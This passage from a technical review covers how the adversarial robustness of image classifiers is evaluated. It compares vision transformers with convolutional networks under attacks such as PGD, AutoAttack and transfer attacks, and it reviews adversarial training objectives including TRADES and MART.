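where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Rescaling the scores changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the most successful fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same loss left 54.00%, and APGD with DLR left 48.53%. Most of the improvement came from the loss, not from the step size.

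AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. APGD with cross-entropy.
2. APGD with a version of DLR that aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries nine classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions and needs only the network's scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

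The table shows why the mixture helps. It lists, by first author, the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and three other defences.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
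| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On Pang's, the cross-entropy attack misses nearly all the adversarial examples. FAB finds none on Xiao's network, where random search works best.

AutoAttack replaced plain PGD as the standard because it gives results like these without tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic networks and got a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. In the exception, the original evaluation was 0.03 points lower but had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. PGD can therefore match AutoAttack with enough restarts and steps.

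AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. Thirty restarts of Square Attack later lowered the robust accuracy of Xiao's network from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image. An ordinary vision transformer has none of these properties if dropout and stochastic depth are off during testing.

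### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause it: an operation without a usable derivative gives a missing or wrong gradient, randomness gives a different gradient each time, and very deep computation makes the gradient vanish or explode. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on these effects. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

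Their paper also lists warning signs, most of which a researcher can check in an afternoon. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) works through them for its own defence on CIFAR-10:

- **Repeated steps should beat one step.** One PGD step left 76.31% accuracy and 20 steps left 43.65%.
- **A direct attack should beat a transferred one.** Adversarial examples made on another adversarially trained network left 59.17%.
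- **A larger budget should do more damage.** Accuracy fell from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255.
- **An unlimited attack should always succeed.** At 255/255, accuracy was 0%.
- **Random search should not find what the gradient missed.** It found nothing, but the test drew only 100 random points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

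The budget test works because an attacker with a budget of 128/255 can turn any image into the same flat grey. The network must then give every image the same class, so its accuracy on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set can be at most 10%. If measured accuracy stays above that, the attack has failed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found such a case in Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence whose accuracy did not reach zero even under unbounded PGD.

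*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists improvement with more attack iterations as a sign of healthy gradients, while Carlini and colleagues want doubling the iterations to make no difference. Both criteria are right, but they apply at different stages. Going from 1 step to 20 should help a great deal, but going from 100 to 200 should not, because by then the attack should have converged.

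A network can pass all these tests and still be less robust than it looks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no clear sign of obfuscated gradients, yet standard attacks overestimated their robustness. One of the several terms in the loss dominated the gradient and pulled the attack in a poor direction, but the attack didn't look stuck because it kept moving.

### What changes with a transformer

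Self-attention is differentiable throughout, so gradient masking has no obvious cause in an undefended transformer. Mahmood and colleagues checked for it with BPDA, an attack that substitutes a smoother function for a hard-to-differentiate layer when it computes gradients. Their four transformers kept between 13.4% and 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but at most 1.8% under ordinary PGD, so the original gradients were evidently usable.

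The transfer test is less dependable for transformers, because the success of a transferred attack depends heavily on the substitute network. The *Supplemental Material* describes transfer attacks on ViT-L/16 in which the attacker trained a smaller transformer on 10% of the data as the substitute. The target kept 53% accuracy when the substitute was pretrained and 92.4% when the same substitute was trained from scratch. A transferred attack may therefore be weak because the substitute was badly chosen, so its weakness is poor evidence that the direct attack is strong.

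Plain PGD also misjudges some transformers more than others. The following comparison uses ImageNet results from Shao and colleagues at a budget of 0.001, about 0.26/255:

| Network | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4% | 48.1% | 7.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 39.8% | 9.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 45.5% | 27.7% | 17.8 points |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2 points |

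The plain ViT-B/16 leads the version with a ResNet front end by 3.4 points under PGD and by 12.1 points under AutoAttack. Evaluating with PGD alone would have missed most of the architecture's effect.

Other attacks exploit attention directly. In a patch attack, the attacker may change one small region of the image freely, but not the rest. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that an adversarial patch draws the attention of DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, towards itself, but leaves the gradient map of a ResNet nearly unchanged.

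*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) uses an attack loss that targets attention. It raises the product of queries and keys for the attacked patch, so that other tokens give that patch more weight. Applying the loss before the softmax avoids the small gradients that the softmax passes back when a weight is near 0 or 1. A patch covering 0.17% of the image reduced one ViT-Base model's accuracy to 1.90%, and the attention losses often did much better than cross-entropy alone. A patch attack based on random search did worse, so a gradient-free attack like Square may not make up for a loss that misses weaknesses in attention.

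AutoAttack is sufficient for testing undefended networks at 8/255, since its first component alone reduces their accuracy to 0%. It does not measure resistance to patches, which exceed the ℓ∞ limit. It is unclear whether AutoAttack is sufficient for adversarially trained transformers under the standard limit, because its reputation is based on tests of convolutional networks. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench's downloadable models, all of them were ResNets or WideResNets. The patch results do not prove that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of adversarially trained transformers, but they are a good reason to add an attack with an attention loss at 8/255 and check whether it causes errors on any images that survived AutoAttack.

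### Sampling error

AutoAttack is slow on robust networks because every surviving image must face all four attacks. One CIFAR-10 WideResNet took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours on a single GPU. Many researchers therefore test on a random subset, which adds sampling error. For robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is 2.2 points with 500 images, 1.6 points with 1,000 and 0.5 points with all 10,000. A result of 50% on 1,000 images is therefore compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 53%. The attack's randomness is negligible by comparison. Four runs of AutoAttack on one WideResNet had a standard deviation of 0.016 points.

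Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 60 withstand the attack only on network A and 90 only on network B. B leads by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. With separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the networks with any confidence. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs, so a claim about architectures requires several trained networks of each kind.

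The formula fails when measured robust accuracy is zero, because it then gives an error of zero. If a model classifies none of 1,000 attacked images correctly, its true robust accuracy could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

Normalised robust accuracy is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack. Mahmood and colleagues in effect report this figure, because they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. This makes little difference to the transformers' results, because their clean accuracies are near 99%.

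Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy can change a ranking when networks differ more in clean accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, Mądry's network had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, a ratio of 50.5%. A second defence from Pang's group had 80.89% and 43.48%, a ratio of 53.8%. Normalising puts the Pang network 3 points ahead, although it is less accurate on both measures. In the extreme case, a program that labels every picture "frog" has 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy and a normalised score of 100%.

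The ratio is fair when clean accuracies are close, or when the question is how much an attack disturbs initially correct decisions. It misleads as a measure of overall quality because it makes weak classifiers, including undertrained ones, look better than they are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, counting only inputs that every system under test handles correctly before the attack. All systems are then compared on the same inputs, though the weakest one limits how many are left. The frog program would still score perfectly, because only frogs would be left, so the raw clean and robust accuracies should always appear beside any normalised figure.

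### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer on a particular image. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein report a lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The gap is usually much wider on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers only the images it was computed for, not new ones.

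Transformers are hard to certify because attention multiplies queries by keys and the resulting weights by values, and all of these depend on the input. A proof has to cover every combination they could take, and the range of possible outputs widens from layer to layer. Mahmood and colleagues describe an early verification method for language transformers that was not applied to large pretrained models such as BERT because it could not produce tight bounds for them.

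## Comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks under ordinary training

In 2021, four research groups attacked vision transformers and convolutional networks trained only on unaltered images. Their measurements conflicted much less than their conclusions. Two groups concluded that transformers are more robust, a third that transformers add no security, and the fourth that earlier comparisons had been unfair.

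### The attack budget

Shao and colleagues tested published ImageNet models as their designers had tuned them. The plain transformers had been pretrained on 14 million images, while most of the convolutional networks had been trained only on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, on 1,000 test images, the transformer ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy, compared with 21.6% for the best convolutional network and 14.3% for a ResNet-18.

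Mahmood and colleagues attacked eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Four were transformers, two were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets with the same kind of pretraining as the transformers, and two were ordinary ResNets trained only on CIFAR-10. All eight had 0% accuracy under APGD and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The transformers kept at most 1.8% accuracy under PGD and at most 5.9% under a variant that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. On ImageNet, with twice the budget, the transformers had 0% accuracy under all four attacks.

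That CIFAR-10 budget is 31 times the one at which ViT-S/16 did so well. When Shao and colleagues raised theirs to 2.6/255, still only a third of the standard budget, no network in their main comparison kept more than 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two groups therefore agree about large budgets but disagree about whether a lead at a quarter of one colour step counts as robustness. It hardly does for security, because image files store whole steps of 1/255 and saving the attacked picture would mostly erase such a small change, though the lead is still useful for telling networks apart.

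The BiT models match the transformers in pretraining and nearly match them in clean accuracy (98.7% for the larger BiT, 98.9% for ViT-B/16). This would make them a good comparison, but both kinds of model scored zero, so they cannot be ranked. They do differ under the one-step FGSM attack, but the differences are erratic. At the same budget, the larger BiT model kept 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of equally small images in 100 classes, while ViT-B/16 went from 39.5% to 20.4%.

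### Pretraining, size and training recipe

Shao and colleagues compared networks that differed in much more than architecture, and the results varied more within the transformer family than between the two families. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, the transformers ranged from 2.4% for Swin-B to 59.8% for the ViT-Base trained with SAM, and the convolutional networks from 6.1% to 21.6%. All four Swin models scored at least 6 points below ResNet-18.

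Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier work had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a ViT-Base with 86 million, and had trained them differently. They chose a more closely matched pair, DeiT-S and ResNet-50. DeiT-S is a vision transformer with 22 million weights and a training recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255 on all 50,000 validation images, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both had zero.

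The transformer's lead shrinks as the two models' training becomes more similar. In Shao and colleagues' results, the pretrained ViT-S/16 beats a 50-layer ResNet variant by 35 points. Replacing the ViT with a published DeiT-S, which had no pretraining and is about the same size as the ResNet, cuts the lead to 17 points. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer and a convolutional network for the same number of epochs and found a lead of 4.3 points.

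Those last 4.3 points do not measure the effect of attention either, because the training recipes still differed. DeiT-S was trained with the AdamW optimiser and three strong augmentations (RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix), while ResNet-50 used plain gradient descent with momentum and none of the three. Bai and colleagues' evidence that matched training removes the advantage against small pixel changes comes from adversarially trained networks, which tied at 35.5% once the ResNet used the transformer's activation function. They did not report the same test for ordinary training, although they are often taken to have shown that the advantage disappears under matched training generally.

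Bai and colleagues ran a matched test with the Texture Patch Attack, which here used four patches of optimised texture to cover up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. They then retrained the ResNet with the transformer's augmentations. CutMix alone raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%, both above the transformer. The ResNet trained with both augmentations still led by 5.6 points when the attack used ten patches. It is not very surprising that augmentation closed the gap, since CutMix trains a network on images with a rectangle from another image pasted in.

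The same augmentations might not close the gap for small pixel changes. CutMix slightly lowered the ℓ∞ sparsity of the ResNet-18 that Olivier and Raj trained, so training the convolutional network with it might widen the transformer's lead instead.

Shao and colleagues chose individually tuned models, arguing that a common recipe can favour one design. This concern has some merit, since Bai and colleagues found that AdamW made the adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapse. Comparing individually tuned models is useful for choosing among published networks. Measuring the effect of the architecture itself requires matching recipes that also work for both designs, which is hard to arrange.

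Architecture does seem to help with a different kind of robustness, accuracy on unusual photographs that no attacker has altered. In tests by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult pictures. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) applies the same 300-epoch recipe to every network and still finds DeiT-S well ahead of ResNet-50 on such out-of-distribution images. Researchers call both properties robustness, so it is easy to cite a result about one as if it were about the other.

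### Rankings that change with the attack

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) compares three pretrained plain transformers, several hybrids that add local processing to a transformer, and three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16) on 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly. The hybrids and convolutional networks had trained only on ImageNet. The paper's main conclusion is that both plain and hybrid transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

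The detailed results are much less uniform. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, ViT-S/16 was the most robust, but the two ResNets did better than ViT-B/16 and about as well as ViT-L/16. Under FGSM, the ResNet beat both ViT-B/16 and ViT-S/16. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, hybrids were the most robust, followed by plain transformers and then ResNets. The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack had similar success against every model except ViT-L/16. An attack that changes as few pixels as possible succeeded every time against all the models.

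When success rates were too similar to distinguish the models, Aldahdooh and colleagues also compared how visibly the attacks changed the images, assuming that a more robust network forces the attacker to make a more visible change. This assumption is reasonable for attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, but the comparison is less informative under a fixed budget, where the attacker has no reason to stop early. Their PGD attack was also weak, since it took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

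The ResNets outperformed ViT-B/16, whereas Shao and colleagues ranked ViT-B/16 above every convolutional network. The architecture was the same in both studies, so it cannot explain the reversal. The two studies used different ViT-B/16 weights, with clean accuracies of 75.7% and 81.8%. Their budgets and PGD settings also differed.

Shao and colleagues suggest that modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which borrows several features from transformers, narrow the gap with vision transformers. The size of the improvement can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Under PGD at 0.26/255, ConvNeXt-S kept 42.4% accuracy and the older 50-layer ResNet variant kept 28.2%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, they kept 15.9% and 13.2%, so most of the improvement disappeared.

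The transformers' lead also does not extend to every kind of small change. Shao and colleagues tried an attack that bends the image slightly instead of altering its colours. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, compared with 10.8% to 11.8% for four convolutional networks. They consider this consistent with their other results, but the sampling error with 1,000 images is about one percentage point, so the result is closer to a tie.

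Shao and colleagues' certified results look better for transformers. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the ℓ2 change that provably, with high probability, does not alter the outcome. Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so Shao and colleagues first trained a denoiser for each one. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, DeiT-S had a certified accuracy of 44.8% and ResNet-50 26.8%. These figures do not depend on an attack, so a weak attack cannot have inflated them. However, the certificate covers the denoiser and the classifier together, and the denoisers for ResNets were harder to train. Before certification, ViT-S/16 had an accuracy of 64.8% on noisy images that had been denoised, and ResNet-50 had 47.8%, a gap of 17 points.

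### How hard harmful changes are to find

Olivier and Raj also measured adversarial sparsity in the ℓ2 norm to compare networks that all score 0%. In this norm, adversarial sparsity is an angle instead of a count of colour values.

On CIFAR-10, all perturbations that use up an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lie on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The method draws a random direction $u$ and lets PGD use only the perturbations within an angle α of it:

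$$\frac{\delta \cdot u}{\|\delta\|_2} > \cos\alpha.$$

A binary search finds the smallest angle α at which the attack still succeeds. Olivier and Raj average this angle over 100 random directions per image and then over 1,000 images. A large angle means harmful perturbations are sparse, because the attacker has to search a wide region to find one.

The angle is a proxy for the share of perturbations that are harmful, and it works if harmful perturbations are scattered fairly evenly over the sphere. If they instead filled exactly half the sphere, the angle would be zero from any starting direction in that half and large from many directions in the other. The average angle would then make the harmful set look smaller than it is.

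A ViT-B/16 with ImageNet pretraining scored 0.183 radians, about 10 degrees. In 3,072 dimensions a cap of that width covers less than one part in $10^{2000}$ of the sphere, yet on average it was wide enough to hold a harmful perturbation. The ResNet-18 networks scored as follows:

| ResNet-18 training | ℓ2 sparsity (radians) |
|---|---|
| Mixup on every image | 0.157 |
| No augmentation | 0.180 |
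| CutMix on every image | 0.185 |
| Random crop and resize | 0.225 |
| RICAP on every image | 0.272 |

Olivier and Raj compare the transformer with a ResNet-18 trained with similar augmentation, find their scores almost equal, and present this as a challenge to Shao and colleagues. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transformer's score is as close to that of the ResNet without augmentation as to that of the ResNet with CutMix. It is well below that of the ResNet with crops. Scores vary so much between images that each average has a standard error of about 0.005, which could account for the first two differences but not the third. The figures do support the conclusion that changing a ResNet's augmentation moves the score far more than replacing a ResNet with this transformer. However, the comparison includes only one transformer, and its pretraining could have hidden an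 effect of the architecture in either direction.

The measure also resembles a small-budget test. At an angle of 0.183, the part of the perturbation that the attacker chooses freely has length $0.5 \times \sin 0.183 \approx 0.09$, and the rest is random. If the network is roughly linear near the image, random noise hardly changes the scores, so the angle mostly reflects the size of the smallest well-aimed change that alters the prediction. Shao and colleagues measured much the same thing in the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet and found transformers clearly more robust, but the CIFAR-10 results in the ℓ2 norm show no sign of this advantage.

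### Fine detail as an explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' greater robustness to a lower reliance on high-frequency patterns. A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry edges, thin lines and fine texture. Convolutional networks learn some fine patterns that people barely notice but that correlate with the correct class in the training data. An attacker can overwrite these patterns with very small changes, so a network that relies less on them should be harder to fool.

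To test this, they ran a 40-step PGD attack, transformed the finished perturbation into frequencies, deleted part of them, and added what was left to the image. One filter kept only the lowest 32×32 block of the 224×224 frequencies, and the other kept only a 192×192 block at the high end. The accuracies below are for a budget of 2.6/255:

| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
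|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 50-layer ResNet variant | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone reduced the ResNet's accuracy to nearly zero, while the plain ViT-B/16 still classified a third of its images correctly. Putting a ResNet in front of the same transformer removed most of this resistance. Since both versions had the same pretraining data, this pair is the best evidence for the explanation that plain transformers rely less on high-frequency detail. Pictures of the first layer's features also support it, showing obvious edges and lines in the convolutional networks and few in ViT-B/16. Aldahdooh and colleagues independently found that JPEG compression and local smoothing, which both remove fine detail, did little to restore plain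 transformers' correct answers after an attack. This would be expected if much of the harmful change was outside the fine detail.

The experiment is flawed because it applies the filter only after the attack has finished, so it identifies which part of an ordinary perturbation does the damage. An attack restricted to high frequencies from the start would optimize only those frequencies and might do much better against ViT-B/16. Filtering after every PGD step would have tested this.

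The explanation also accounts for only part of the vulnerability. ViT-B/16 did slightly worse than the ResNet against the low-frequency part of the perturbation, and both models failed almost completely against the whole perturbation.

Aldahdooh and colleagues' frequency maps are harder to reconcile with that explanation. In them, perturbations against ResNet-50 are concentrated in the low frequencies, while those against transformers are spread across the whole range. Aldahdooh and colleagues offer nearly the reverse explanation, that transformers are more robust because the attacker has to disturb more frequencies. Both observations could be correct, since the strongest part of a perturbation need not be the part that causes the error. But the maps are examples from individual images, and the pattern depends on the attack. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of all changes,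 perturbations against the ResNets were spread more widely than those against ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16.

Smoothly enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 to 224×224 puts nearly all its content into the lowest 32×32 block of frequencies, the same block that the low-frequency filter kept. An attacker who may change only the original pixels is therefore confined to the frequencies where ViT-B/16 had no advantage on ImageNet. If the frequency account is right, a pretrained transformer should lose most of its lead on CIFAR-10 against such an attacker, which would fit the sparsity result.

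### Attacks that transfer between architectures

Transformers and convolutional networks might misclassify different adversarial images even if they are about equally easy to fool. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making adversarial examples for one network and giving them to another. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, tried three attacks, and reported the highest share that the second network misclassified. Where both networks have the same name, the second is a separately trained copy.

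| Attacked network | ViT-B/16 fooled | ViT-L/16 fooled | Larger BiT fooled | ResNet-56 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 88.9% | 45.0% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Larger BiT | 20.3% | 13.7% | 100.0% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 85.9% |

Attacks transfer easily between the two transformers but rarely from a convolutional network to a transformer. Examples made for ViT-L/16 fool the larger BiT model 44.7% of the time, compared with 13.7% in the other direction. Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on ImageNet and suggest that attacks on transformers transfer better because they depend less on fine patterns peculiar to one model.

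Mahmood and colleagues describe transformers, BiT models and ResNets as three separate groups, but the table shows that architecture alone does not explain the grouping. BiT and ResNet-56 are both convolutional, yet attacks rarely transfer between them. Adversarial examples made for transformers fool BiT more often than those made for ResNet-56 do. The transformers and BiT share their pretraining, and ResNet-56 had none, so training data may matter as much as architecture. On ImageNet, where all the networks had at least trained on the same target images, the effect of architecture is clearer: examples made for ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT model 55.3% of the time and ViT-B/16 23.8%.

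Low transfer suggests a defence. Keep one transformer and one BiT model, and let chance decide which of them classifies each image. On ImageNet, an attack that always fools the transformer but fools BiT only 26.3% of the time would succeed in about 63% of cases. An attacker who knows both models can do better by attacking them together. Mahmood and colleagues built such an attack, the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which moves each colour value according to the sign of

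$$G = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \nabla_x L_k + \sum_{v} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \nabla_x L_v.$$

The first sum runs over the convolutional networks and the second over the transformers. $L$ is each network's loss, and α is a weight the attacker chooses. The map $\phi_v$ marks the parts of the image the transformer attends to, and ⊙ multiplies it with the gradient element by element.

SAGA succeeded in 91.8% of cases on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10, but the defence was already weak on CIFAR-10. By the same calculation, attacking ViT-L/16 alone would succeed there about 70% of the time, because so many of the adversarial examples made against it also fool BiT. SAGA's success also depends on how it weights the two models. With equal weights, it succeeded in only 52.5% of cases on CIFAR-10.

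The pair did better against attackers who could not see the weights. Against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and up to 10,000 queries per image, the pair's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.5 points higher than a single model's. Another attacker fine-tuned a pretrained transformer as a substitute, using the whole training set with labels from the defence. The pair's robust accuracy against this attack was 57%, a gain of 26.2 points. Some of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice rather than the difference in architecture, because RayS compares predictions for nearby images, and chance changes in those predictions disrupt its search. An attacker could repeat each query and count the answers, but this would take more queries.

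Combining a vision transformer with a convolutional network can therefore hinder an attacker who has no access to the models, but it gives little protection once the attacker has their weights.

### Confounds and the conclusion that survives

| Study | Data | Size | Augmentation | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Plain transformers pretrained on 14 million images, most convolutional networks on ImageNet only | Unmatched, 2 to 304 million weights | Each designer's own | AutoAttack, with a clear lead only at very small budgets |
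| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Plain transformers pretrained, all others on ImageNet only | Unmatched, 22 to 304 million weights | Each designer's own | Ten-step PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255 to 4/255, plus other norms |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Transformers and BiT pretrained, ResNets on CIFAR-10 only | Unmatched | No effect visible at 0% | About 8/255 on CIFAR-10, too strong to rank the networks |
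| Bai and colleagues | Matched, ImageNet only | Matched, 22 and 25 million weights | Strong for the transformer, none of it for the ResNet | AutoAttack at 0.26/255 and 4/255 |
| Olivier and Raj | Transformer pretrained, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only | Unmatched | Similar, by their account | PGD restricted by angle, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |

These differences do not change the result at large perturbation budgets. With ordinary training, vision transformers and convolutional networks both fail almost completely at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, whatever their size or pretraining.

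The published plain transformers usually withstand attacks on ImageNet better than the convolutional networks in these studies when the perturbation is a fraction of one colour step. In the most closely matched comparison, the transformer leads by 4.3 points, but the augmentation still differs, so attention could contribute anything from nothing to somewhat more than 4.3 points.

The evidence that transformers are more robust is even weaker on CIFAR-10. It consists of the 3-point lead that Shao and colleagues found for a pretrained ViT over a WideResNet, and the sparsity measurements do not support the claim. A fair test would train both architectures from scratch on the same 50,000 images with the same augmentation, repeat each training run several times, and attack the original pixels at several budgets below about 2/255, where ordinarily trained networks still differ.

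## Adversarial training of vision transformers

Transformers and convolutional networks given ordinary training have almost no accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can raise a vision transformer above 50%, but it is easy to get wrong. Two papers presented recipes that work. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu et al., 2022) mainly studied ViT and Swin on CIFAR-10. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) tuned a variant called XCiT on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks trained on millions of generated images have since scored higher than both, but the papers' ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, still help explain which choices matter.

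### One training step

Mo and colleagues start from a pretrained ViT-Base and shrink its patch filters from 16×16 to 4×4. With their settings, one update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and apply random crops and flips.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation, with every colour value drawn between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, with the weights fixed.
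4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights. If the gradient's ℓ2 length exceeds 1, scale it down to 1.
5. Update the weights and discard the perturbations.

With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven times as much compute as in ordinary training, so the 40 epochs that Mo and colleagues use take about as much compute as 440 ordinary epochs. Training with two attack steps takes three times as much compute as ordinary training, and with one step it takes twice as much.

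### The PGD, TRADES and MART objectives

The procedure above minimises the PGD objective, which is the average cross-entropy on attacked images. Unaltered images play no direct part in it. TRADES brings them back. Write $p(x)$ for the list of class probabilities that the network gives image $x$. TRADES minimises the average of

$$L(x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

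The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change the attack causes in the predicted probabilities, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual CIFAR-10 setting of β = 6, and its attack takes ten PGD steps that increase the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. The KL term is at its minimum when δ is zero, so its gradient vanishes there and the attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image.

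MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, concentrates on images that the network gets wrong even before the attack. With $x'$ for the attacked image, its loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{c\neq y} p_c(x')\Big) + \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms raise the probability of the true class and lower that of the most probable wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ weights the consistency term for each image. It is 0.1 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image, and 0.8 if that probability is 0.2.

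None of these objectives depends on the architecture, so researchers apply them to transformers unchanged. Mo and colleagues tried TRADES and MART on small transformers, without CutMix or Mixup:

| Network | Objective | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | TRADES | 78.70% | 49.63% | 46.25% |
| DeiT-Ti | MART | 71.70% | 49.52% | 44.34% |
| Swin-Ti | TRADES | 79.41% | 49.30% | 45.74% |
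| Swin-Ti | MART | 75.19% | 49.82% | 44.54% |

TRADES and MART look about equally good under PGD, with MART ahead on Swin-Ti, but TRADES does better on both networks under AutoAttack. MART's lower clean accuracy is not very surprising, since no term in its loss directly rewards classifying clean images correctly.

### Pretraining

Mo and colleagues found that ViT-Base underfit when trained adversarially from random weights, classifying only about 30% of its attacked training images correctly. Pretraining on unaltered ImageNet images raised its AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points. Pretraining on 14 million images instead of 1.2 million slightly lowered this accuracy.

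This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining on unaltered images does not make a network robust, because they were describing networks that never trained on adversarial examples. Here, pretraining only provides a starting point from which adversarial training can succeed.

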